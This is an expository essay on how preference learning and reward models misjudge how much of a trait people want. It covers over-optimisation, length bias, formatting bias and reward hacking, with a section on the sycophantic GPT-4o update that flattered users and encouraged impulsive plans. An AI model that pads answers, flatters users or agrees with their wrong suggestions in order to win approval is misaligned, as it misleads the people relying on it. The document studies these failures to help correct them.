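People comparing options seem to overestimate how much a difference in amount will affect their happiness. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, a 2021 replication of work by Hsee and Jiao Zhang, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues note that people often compare options when choosing but then experience only one. They asked people to imagine having written a book that sold 80, 160 or 240 copies. Those who considered several sales figures together predicted a larger difference in happiness between 80 and 160 copies, or 160 and 240, than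 the researchers found between people who each considered one figure. FORRT's replication database lists the overall outcome as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*. The sales were also imagined, so the evidence doesn't show how happy real authors were.

Many attributes that a system can easily increase are hard for people to judge without a comparison. Hardly anyone who reads a single answer thinks it has too few words or examples, but the difference is obvious when a longer answer is beside it. This is a danger for preference learning, because side-by-side comparisons can give such attributes more weight than they have for a user who sees only one answer.

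The problem would remain if people rated single answers instead of comparing them, because people judging one option rely on whatever standard is available. They judged the ice cream against the size of its cup, and a reader might similarly judge an answer by whether it fills the screen.

### Feature fatigue

Using a product can change people's minds about how much they want from it. Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005), in *Feature Fatigue*, asked people to choose between digital audio or video players with 7, 14 and 21 features, and about 62% chose the one with the most. In a second study, participants designing their own player chose an average of about 20 features from a list of 25. They expected extra features to make a player harder to use, but gave this little weight.

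In a third study, participants used simulated video players on a computer. Before use, 66% chose the player with more features, but after use only 44% did. After trying the players, people cared less about what a player could do and more about how easy it was to use.

Using the players had taught people how much trouble the features caused. Unlike with the dictionaries, a switch from comparing options to seeing only one can't explain the result, because people were still choosing between players after they had used them. For the more-is-better assumption, this means the features had an offsetting drawback all along, but people underestimated it until they had to deal with it.

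A system trained on the choices buyers made before use would learn to add features. More of those choices would make it more confident, even if most buyers later wished they had picked the simpler player. Similarly, a long plan from a chatbot may look thorough beside a short one but prove tedious to follow, which a judge who never carries it out won't discover.

The third study doesn't show that seven features is ideal, or that people should always choose the simpler product. Someone who spends a month with a player may master features that were confusing in a short session, so judgements made after brief use are a better guide to early experience than to long-term use.

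### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what happens when people's judgements depend on what it calls hidden context, which is information the reward model doesn't receive. This includes who made the judgement, what instructions they followed, and even the day of the week, if preferences vary with it.

They prove that if every pair of options is compared equally often, with unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning:

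$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \text{ preferred to } b),$$

where *n* is the number of options. The rule counts how often an option wins, and ignores how much the result matters to the people judging.

Their example is a chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose also that including this information lowers an answer's value by 1 unit for each high-income student and raises it by 20 for each low-income student. Including it then raises the average value by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units. But answers without the information win 80% of comparisons, so the reward model gives them the higher score.

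If the information were worth only 2 units to each low-income student, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, but the comparisons would be the same as before, provided that everyone picks the answer they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data.

Pooling can also make scores depend on which other options are in the data, even if each person's preferences are fixed. Suppose 55% of readers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. With only A and B in the data, A wins 55% of the time and gets the higher score. When C is added, A still wins 55% of its comparisons, but B wins 72.5% because everyone prefers B to C, so the reward model scores B above A.

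If hidden context acts as random noise that affects every option independently and in the same way, the reward model generally still ranks options by their average value. Tired judges who make more mistakes about everything fit this description fairly well. Urgency in the emergency example doesn't, because it lowers the value of detailed instructions in particular.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a public dataset from Anthropic that combined two sets of comparisons, one in which people chose the more helpful answer and another in which they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each set and on both together. They then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers and tested how often each model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one.

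| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy is to predict a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide spread suggests that people judged such answers by different standards. In one version, the visible features of an answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. This drop shows that the method detected the mixture without any information about it.

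Scoring each answer by the bottom end of its spread then reduced the share of harmful answers that scored higher to 13.4% in the best version, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness. This is useful when the main aim is to avoid answers some people would strongly reject. It would work less well for the mechanic, because if some people want full instructions and others want brief ones, a cautious rule tends to select medium-length instructions, which are too short for the manual and too long for the fire.

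### Why a richer description of the answers isn't enough

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* why giving the reward model more information about each answer can fail to solve the problem. A reward model converts an answer into internal features, then converts those features into a score, so two answers with identical features must receive the same score.

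Dong and colleagues prove that the model's avoidable error in predicting pooled choices splits exactly into two parts. The first, embedding loss, comes from treating different answers as the same. The second, agreement cost, arises because there may be no single set of scores that fits the pooled preferences, even once the features are chosen.

Pooled contexts can easily produce preferences of this kind. Suppose equal numbers of readers are in a hurry, studying a subject or fixing a fault, and rank three answers as follows:

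| Readers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | Checklist | Explanation | Worked example |
| Studying | Explanation | Worked example | Checklist |
| Fixing a fault | Worked example | Checklist | Explanation |

Two thirds of readers prefer the checklist to the explanation, two thirds prefer the explanation to the worked example, and two thirds prefer the worked example to the checklist. To match these figures, each answer's score would have to exceed the next one's by ln 2, or about 0.69. But the differences between scores always cancel around a loop:

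$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + (r_3 - r_1) = 0.$$

Three differences of 0.69 add up to 2.08, so no scores can fit. The model's best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

Dong and colleagues use the same percentages to compare two sets of features. If the features can't distinguish the checklist from the worked example, the model again does best by predicting 50% for everything, and all of its error is embedding loss. Features that distinguish all three answers remove the embedding loss, but an equal agreement cost replaces it, so the richer features reveal the conflict but don't resolve it.

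More generally, they prove that a lower bound on embedding loss falls or stays the same as features become richer, while a lower bound on agreement cost rises or stays the same. They also show that training features and scores together doesn't guarantee a good balance. In experiments that included joke ratings and sushi rankings, total error was often lowest with a medium number of features.

If a richer set of features keeps all the old information, the model can ignore the additions and reproduce its previous scores, so the best possible fit to the pooled choices can't get worse. A lowest point in the middle, as in that last result, must come from restrictions on the scores or from imperfect fitting. It isn't a reason to give reward models as little information as possible.

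The loop would disappear if the model's input included whether the reader is in a hurry, studying or fixing a fault, because each of these groups has an ordinary ranking that scores can fit. Extra information about the answers can't remove the loop.

### Giving the reward model the context

The obvious reply to the examples in this section is that a reward model can take context as an input. For the mechanic, let *d* be the level of detail, and let *c* be 1 in an emergency and 0 otherwise. The score

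$$r(d, c) = d - 2cd$$

rises by 1 per step for the manual and falls by 1 per step in an emergency. The context has to change the effect of detail, as it does in the term 2*cd*. A separate bonus or penalty for emergencies would achieve nothing, since both sets of instructions in a comparison would receive it and it would cancel out.

Reward models for chatbots already receive the user's request along with the answer. If the request mentions a fire or asks for a short reply, the model can learn to score detail differently. If the request reveals that a student has a low income, that also solves the Pell Grant problem, because the system can give that student the information and leave it out for others instead of averaging their interests.

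A model can sometimes infer unstated context. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proposes a reward model that uses a person's earlier choices to predict the next one. It can adapt to a new person without further training.

They prove that a simple version of this model can remain biased even after reading unlimited choices, because choices reveal strong preferences less clearly than weak ones. If each choice is coded as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, the average choice is 0.46 when the score difference is 1 and 0.99 when it is 5. So a preference five times as strong produces a signal only about twice as large, and the model's fixed linear rule can't correct for this for every person.

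Adding response times removes the bias, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. But the result is about a particular one-layer network. In the same setting, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's preferences from enough varied choices, so choices alone can contain the information needed.

Past choices are most useful for predicting lasting tastes. A mechanic's long history of choosing detailed manuals would mislead the system during a fire, when the mechanic needs brief instructions. Urgency, tiredness and the room someone is in can change from one request to the next, and people often don't think to mention them.

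Even a model with an input for context needs examples in which the context varies. If every comparison comes from people reading manuals, *c* is always 0, and the data are equally consistent with detail being good, bad or irrelevant in an emergency. Asking office workers to imagine a fire would supply some comparisons, but a person calmly reading two sets of instructions may underestimate how hard it is to read in a panic.

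The context also includes how people make their judgements. If all the data come from side-by-side comparisons by people who haven't used either option, a reward model can't learn how those people would feel about one option after a month of using it.

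## Language models: length, agreement and other traits carried too far

Unlike a video game, a chatbot has no real score, and having people judge every answer it produces during training would cost too much. Much of the evidence on language models therefore comes from experiments in which a large reward model judges the answers in place of people.

### Quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They had this "gold" model choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices, just as ordinary reward models are trained on people's choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy.

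As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed, peaked and fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Two formulas fitted the gold score well, one for best-of-*N* sampling and one for reinforcement learning (RL):

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The value of α governs the early gains, and β governs the later losses. For best-of-*N* sampling the divergence is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so the curve is easy to compute. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, it looks like this:

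| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The decline is slow, and the answer the proxy scores highest out of a million is still much better than the first answer generated. Under this formula, the gold score returns to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks, which in the example would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, because each step starts from where the last one ended.

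Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-*N* formula using data up to *N* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Losses were smaller with larger proxies. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence only stopped the policy sooner and did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings.

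The researchers attribute most of the fall to optimised answers that differ from the ones the proxy was trained on. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow normal distributions with the same variance. Each extra point on the proxy then brings half a point of gold score on average, however high the proxy goes, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's score but never falls.

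They also acknowledge that the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. If the gold model itself scored padding too highly, the experiment would count padding as an improvement.

### The curve in newer experiments

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also describes these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly on length, as did models that had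 to stay closer to the original.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the policy may use.

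Their theory assumes that each possible answer's gold score is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves by *K* can then gain at most σ√(2*K*), however good its information is. The number of comparisons also limits the gain. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different answers, and the best of 2*M* draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 ln 2*M*) above average. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises this second limit by about 11%.

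To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and had them choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, plain ln *M* explained 99.0%, and a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. The results for that proxy therefore fit both logarithmic forms about equally well, but they do show that ten times the data brings far less than ten times the benefit.

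In this theory, answers have no length, tone or other attributes, and comparing two of them gives no information about a third. The gains still level off, so a flattening curve is not by itself evidence that people have had enough of any trait.

### Length: a modest preference that grows

People tend to prefer longer answers, but only modestly. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. In a separate collection judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239 words.

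Reward models can exaggerate people's preference for longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset from Anthropic in which people had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. A reward model with 7 billion parameters matched their choice in 81% of those pairs, but in only 57% of the pairs where they had chosen the shorter answer, so it must have picked the longer answer in about 65% of all pairs. A second model, with 9 billion parameters, picked the longer answer in about 69%.

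Optimisation then makes answers longer. In an experiment in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), training against an ordinary reward model raised the average length of a language model's answers from 198 to 261. The training did more than pad the answers, as GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers better than the untrained model's in 50% of comparisons and worse in 16%.

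Length corrections often assume that the reward rises by the same amount with every extra word. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption by training a small network to predict the reward from an answer's length alone. The predicted reward rose in nearly a straight line up to about 100 tokens (perhaps 75 words), then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly.

So, unlike a small ReLU network, this reward model did not continue its early trend indefinitely. But the plotted answers run only to about 300 tokens, so how the model would score the 1,000-word answer is as uncertain as before. The curve also averages over different questions and answers, and the 250-token answers may have been worse than the 100-token ones in ways other than length.

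Zhao and colleagues then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer followed the fitted curve. The corrected 7-billion-parameter model picked the longer answer in about 57% of pairs, almost exactly as often as people had. A language model trained on its choices gave answers averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 under the ordinary reward model. GPT-4 preferred the model with shorter answers to a fixed reference 67% of the time, and the one with longer answers 62% of the time. Since GPT-4 usually favours long answers, this is good evidence that much of the extra length was padding.

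### When the request determines the length

Applying the same length correction to every request can remove length that people wanted. Bu and colleagues contrast a request to "explain to me like I'm five", which calls for some elaboration, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, which a sentence or two can answer. Their reward model scores quality and length separately, then weights the length score according to the request.

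They trained language models against this reward model and two that suppress length uniformly, one by balancing the training data and one by separating length from quality (a method called ODIN). GPT-4o then compared each trained model with the one trained on the ordinary reward:

| Training | Average length | Wins against ordinary reward | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 198 | 16% | 50% |
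| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Length weighted by request | 228 | 37% | 28% |
| Ordinary reward | 261 | – | – |

The starting model and ODIN's model wrote answers of almost the same length but had very different results, so something besides length mattered a great deal. The table therefore doesn't establish an ideal length of about 228.

The study's evidence about individual requests is also weaker than it first appears. Bu and colleagues labeled test comparisons "length-sensitive" or "length-neutral" according to whether the preferred answer was longer than the rejected one, not by what the user had asked, but a short answer can win because the long one was wrong. Their evidence from human ratings on forums about academia, cooking, baking and law is more convincing. The link between length and ratings was stronger in some forums than in others, and the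 reward model that took the request into account followed those differences more closely than ODIN did.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a wordier version of the correct one (477). An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at the ordinary lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was the wordier version. Several of the newest models were more likely to reject a correct answer when it was wordy. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

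A reward model can therefore learn errors other than treating more as better. Not all reward models overvalue length, so subtracting points for it in every one would make some of the newest ones worse.

### Agreement with the user

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It endorsed people's doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

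The following month, OpenAI explained that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers. The results of OpenAI's routine tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not use any test specifically for sycophancy when deciding whether to release the update.

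Several changes went out together, so the episode can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. But it does show that people can approve of single answers without wanting an assistant that always behaves that way.

A reward model can learn to favour agreement even from judges who always prefer the correct answer. Suppose users suggest answers to their own questions and are right 80% of the time. Answers that agree with the user will win 80% of comparisons against answers that disagree. If agreement is all the reward model can detect, it will give agreement a bonus of ln 4, or about 1.39 points. A policy that maximises this reward always agrees, so it is right 80% of the time. If it could have answered 95% of the questions correctly without help, training has made it less accurate.

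This is misattribution, since the judges cared about correctness. It also depends on context, because agreeing is right when the user is right.

Fein and colleagues measured the problem in their five reward models. For each model, they used only questions it had judged correctly when the user made no suggestion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion to the user's message and counted how often the model gave the suggested answer the highest score.

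| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

A model that ignored suggestions would score 0% in the first column of figures and 100% in the second. AllenAI's model looks much like the example above, since it accepts almost all right suggestions but also most wrong ones. But a right suggestion made the DeBERTa model *less* accurate, which a bonus for agreement can't explain. Many of its original successes were probably lucky guesses.

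The researchers reduced the length bias by finding and removing the direction in the network's internal signals that separated long answers from short ones. The same method failed for agreement, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. The network's representation of agreement apparently overlaps with information it needs.

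### When one trait goes down and another goes up

Correcting a reward for one trait can change others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a leading reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each version four times.

| | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
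| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance of more confidence in a right answer than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so an engineer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a complete success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they were, so the penalty caused the change.

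A small calculation shows how a penalty on one trait can move another. Suppose length and hedging (phrases such as "I'm not sure, but") both vary among a model's answers, with a correlation of 0.5. Let the two follow a joint normal distribution, measure each in standard deviations, and suppose the reward subtracts one point per unit of length and ignores hedging. Under a KL penalty with weight τ, the best policy changes the average of each trait by

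$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = -\frac{1}{\tau}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{hedging}} = -\frac{0.5}{\tau}.$$

With τ = 1, answers become one standard deviation shorter and half a standard deviation less hedged, because shorter answers contain less hedging. If the model's hedging had been unrelated to length, the penalty would not have changed it.

Lamparth and colleagues describe the effect as optimisation pressure moving from one trait to another. Their experiment fits that description, but part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. A model under pressure to be brief may leave out not only hedges but also the reasoning that helps it answer trivia questions correctly.

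Length and sycophancy are also connected. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and between posts. Penalising length might therefore favour sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

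Tests on a fixed collection of answers can't reliably reveal these effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model and correction, with identical scores on such a collection, can lead to four different outcomes depending on which language model engineers train. The correction may work without side effects, work but worsen another trait, replace one bias with another, or overcorrect and lower quality. Engineers can distinguish these outcomes by measuring quality and several traits in the trained model's own answers, but not by computing any statistic from the fixed collection, even if it includes the true quality of every answer.

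When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested one published correction, it seemed to work well across all prompts combined, cutting the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy has to choose between answers to the same prompt, and within individual prompts, all four of the newer reward models ended up penalising length. In three of them, this penalty was stronger than the original bias, whether that had been for or against length. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had been eliminated and not just shifted elsewhere.

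### Extrapolating the model itself

Researchers can also extrapolate without using a reward at all. Chujie Zheng and colleagues introduced a method called model extrapolation, or ExPO, in 2024. It takes a model's weights before and after preference training and moves them further along the same line:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{after}} + a\,(\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}).$$

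With *a* = 0.5, the new weights are 1.5 times as far from the starting point as the trained weights. This requires no further training. In one experiment, extrapolating from a model that had completed 20% of its DPO training produced a model that outperformed the fully trained one. The method also improved several publicly available models on standard chatbot benchmarks.

A moderate step improves quality but a large one reduces it, so Zheng and colleagues searched for the best step size, *a*, for each model. One reason to expect this pattern is that, for small steps, quality changes by roughly *ga* − *ha*²/2, where *g* is the initial slope along the line and *h* is how quickly that slope falls. If both are positive, quality peaks at *a* = *g*/*h*. The initial slope is usually larger for a model that stopped training early than for one that finished.

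This looks like a pure case of the more-is-better assumption, since it adds more of whatever preference training changed. But when it improves a half-trained model, it may only bring the model to where ordinary training was heading. And a decline at large steps doesn't necessarily mean that the model has more of any trait than people want, because pushing a network's weights far enough in almost any direction will eventually damage its ability to write.

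### Three causes of the same curve

A rise and fall in quality can have at least three causes, and engineers would need to respond differently to each.

Misattribution is the best established, because Zhang and colleagues produced it deliberately. They started with about 72,000 comparisons, filtered to exclude answers with bold text or lists, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the formatting. With roughly 500 such pairs, or 0.7% of the data, the resulting reward model scored the bold version higher in 88% of otherwise identical pairs, up from 57.5%. For lists, the figure rose from 51% to 77.5%. Language models trained against such reward models used more of the formatting. Nobody in the experiment had judged the formatted answers to be better, so the extra bold text was not evidence of what people wanted.

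Another cause is that a reward model can misjudge unfamiliar answers, even if it has credited the right attribute. Gao, Schulman and Hilton favour this explanation, but the other causes may also have contributed, because their data don't show which attributes the proxy models overvalued, and a gold model can itself give its highest scores to answers of a certain length.

The remaining possibility is that people want only a limited amount of a trait. The length results are compatible with this, particularly the finding that answers with an average length of 228 beat answers with an average length of 261. But the results are equally compatible with the longer answers being padded, because those answers also differed in content.

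Until engineers know why a model carries a trait too far, they can't tell whether to look for better labels, collect comparisons of more unusual answers, or ask people how much of the trait they want.

### Edits that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate these causes by changing one attribute at a time, over a wide range, and asking people to rate the results. If length is the attribute, they might write versions of the same answer with 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 words, all containing the same facts. Suppose the reward model's training data covered 50 to 200 words. People's ratings should then follow a different pattern under each cause:

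| Why quality fell during optimisation | Ratings from 50 to 200 words | Ratings above 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Flat or falling | Flat or falling |
| Reward errors on unfamiliar answers | Rising | Still rising |
| People want only so much | Rising | Falling after some point |

If ratings were flat throughout, the researchers would need a second set of answers in which longer answers also contained more useful facts. If ratings rose in this set, that would show that people had wanted facts all along. If they rose and then fell, the cause might be that readers had enough facts, or that 1,600 words take a long time to read. Putting the extra facts under headings would help distinguish between these causes, because readers could more easily skip what they didn't want.

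The answers should respond to several kinds of request, and each rater should see only one version, because people notice differences in amount much more when comparing side by side. Asking raters again after they have used the answer would also be worthwhile. The study would be a manageable size. If researchers also ran head-to-head comparisons, 400 judgements for each neighbouring pair of lengths would put a true preference of 60% four standard errors from an even split.

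Several studies have made edits of this kind but used models as the judges. Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs of answers for each of several formatting features, identical except for that feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emojis in 87% of pairs and the version with bold text in 90%. In comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, emojis appeared in 0.7% of preferred answers and 0.6% of the others, so people probably don't share GPT-4 Turbo's preference for them. Confirming this would require showing the edited pairs to people.

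Fein and colleagues also tested expressions of doubt by editing answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Like the test with wordy mathematics answers, this one compares only two amounts of an attribute, so it can't locate a peak.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, rewrite preferred answers to neutralise features such as formatting, tone and wordiness, while keeping the main content. If the rewrite weakens or reverses the reward model's preference, that comparison counts for less in training. This raised accuracy on the hardest part of a reward-model benchmark from 41% to 50%. The researchers had to repeat the test throughout training. When they ran it only once, before training began, accuracy fell to 38.5%, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts the test was meant to detect.

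Even naming the attribute behind a preference is difficult. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read two answers and propose why a reward model had scored one higher. They tested each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Although they could rescore as many edits as they liked, GPT-4o's proposals for one reward model passed both tests 36% of the time, and those of the best specially trained model passed 48% of the time. People's reasons for preferring an answer are unlikely to be any easier to guess from the answers alone.

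## Ways to learn how much is enough

A ranking of answers that are all 150 words or shorter can't show at what length a reader would like answers to stop. Engineers can collect different comparisons, make high scores count for less, or keep the system close to examples that people have already judged. Each remedy helps keep a different assumption true, and each either takes people's time or causes the system to miss some improvements.

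### Comparisons with too much

The simplest remedy is to show people an example with more of the attribute than they are likely to want. Suppose the reader compares the 150-word answer with a 1,000-word one and chooses the shorter. The three scores that fitted the original ranking equally well give this choice very different probabilities:

| Score | Chance of choosing 150 words over 1,000 | Same chance if a tenth of judgements are random |
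|---|---|---|
| Rising | 4 in 100 million | 5% |
| Level after 200 words | 27% | 29% |
| Falling after 200 words | over 99.999% | 95% |

If the reader chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, this one comparison almost rules out the rising score. If a tenth of judgements are random, the comparison favours the falling score over the rising one by 19 to 1, and a second reader making the same choice raises the odds to 361 to 1.

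A score that rises more gently with length could still be consistent with a single comparison that the shorter answer wins. Under the score with diminishing returns, which gave the 1,000-word answer 4.9 points, the shorter answer would still win 13% of the time. But no score that keeps rising with length can predict that most readers prefer the shorter answer. If 70 of 100 readers choose it, such a score can at best come close to predicting an even split, and the readers' choices are about 3,700 times as likely under a score that predicts 70% as under an even split.

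These comparisons test together whether more of a quality keeps helping and whether it brings no offsetting drawback, but they can't show which of the two assumptions failed. They test whether preferences are stable only if people make the comparisons in the situations where they will use the answers. Someone also has to produce the excessive examples. This is easy with text, but examples of a robot moving fast enough to frighten people should probably be produced in a simulator.

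### Rewards with an ideal point

Comparisons past the peak are useful only if the reward can rise and then fall. Suppose 73% of readers prefer 100 words to 50, 73% prefer 150 to 100, and 73% prefer 150 to 400. The best-fitting straight line has a slightly negative slope, about −0.1 points per 50 words, because the last comparison spans a much larger difference in length than the other two. A system using this line as its reward would make answers as short as possible, even though most readers preferred 100 words to 50.

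An ideal-point reward scores an example by its distance from the amount people like best. In the simplest version, an answer of *x* words has the score

$$r(x) = -k(x-m)^2,$$

where *m* is the ideal length and *k* sets how quickly liking falls on either side. The difference between the scores of two answers is then

$$r(x) - r(y) = k\,(x-y)(2m-x-y),$$

so readers tend to prefer the longer answer when the ideal lies beyond the midpoint between the two lengths, and the shorter one otherwise. Clyde Coombs, whose theory of tradeoffs also predicts single peaks, developed this way of reading preferences under the name of unfolding.

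The formula is a quadratic, so engineers can fit it with ordinary logistic regression on the differences in *x* and *x*². For the four lengths above, the best fit peaks at about 246 words. It predicts majorities of 76%, 69% and 73%, while the actual majority of readers was 73% each time.

These comparisons are good evidence that there is a peak, but poor evidence of where it is. Suppose liking rises by one point per 50 words up to the peak. To fit the readers' choices perfectly, the peak must then be at 200 words if liking falls half as fast afterward, 250 if it falls at the same rate, and 300 if it falls twice as fast.

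More comparisons can narrow the range of possible ideal lengths. For a single reader who always chooses the length closer to their ideal, the original ranking and the choice of 150 words over 1,000 put that ideal between 125 and 575 words. Comparing 250 words with 450 would halve that range, and six comparisons chosen this way would reduce it to about 7 words.

Real readers are less consistent, and they find answers harder to tell apart near the peak. Under the fitted quadratic, they would prefer 250 words to 230 only 50.4% of the time. Picking the worse answer hardly matters here, because people like both almost equally. Differences between people's ideals are a larger problem, because fitting a peak for each person takes many more comparisons.

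### Asking again as the system changes

Engineers can find out how much is too much by continuing to collect comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did in their main experiments. Suppose a reader's ideal answer is 200 words long, and the policy's answers start at 150 words and grow 50% longer with each round of training. The reader prefers the 225-word answers from the first round to the original ones, but also prefers them to the answers of about 338 words from the second. The new comparisons show after two rounds that the answers have become too long, whereas a policy trained only on the original comparisons would keep making them longer.

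This also helps with attribution. A policy that pads its answers produces long answers with few facts, a kind missing from the original examples, and people can then reject them. The drawbacks are that people have to keep doing this work and that the system has to produce bad answers before anyone can correct them.

Researchers can also separate the attributes before training begins. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains image and video generators to follow requests for a particular look, such as oil painting or Japanese anime. Examples with and without the look usually differ in subject and scene as well, so a reward model can learn the wrong difference. The paper therefore pairs examples that have the look with examples of similar content that lack it. It also gives more weight to real examples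 that resemble what the generator can already produce.

For oil paintings, a reward trained on these examples produced a slightly stronger style than one trained on ordinary labelled examples (76.1 against 74.5 on a percentile scale) and a higher image-quality score (10.1 against 9.8). The generator had scored 10.8 for quality before this training, so better attribution did not remove the tradeoff between style and quality.

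### Making high scores count for less

Another approach leaves the reward model alone and changes how much the policy gains from a high score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare several ways of doing this. One is a log-sigmoid transformation that Wang and colleagues derived in 2024:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \ln \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

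Here *r* is the reward model's score, and *r*<sub>ref</sub> is an estimate of the 85th percentile of reference answers' scores. Each extra point of score adds nearly a full point of reward when *r* is far below *r*<sub>ref</sub>, and almost nothing when it is far above.

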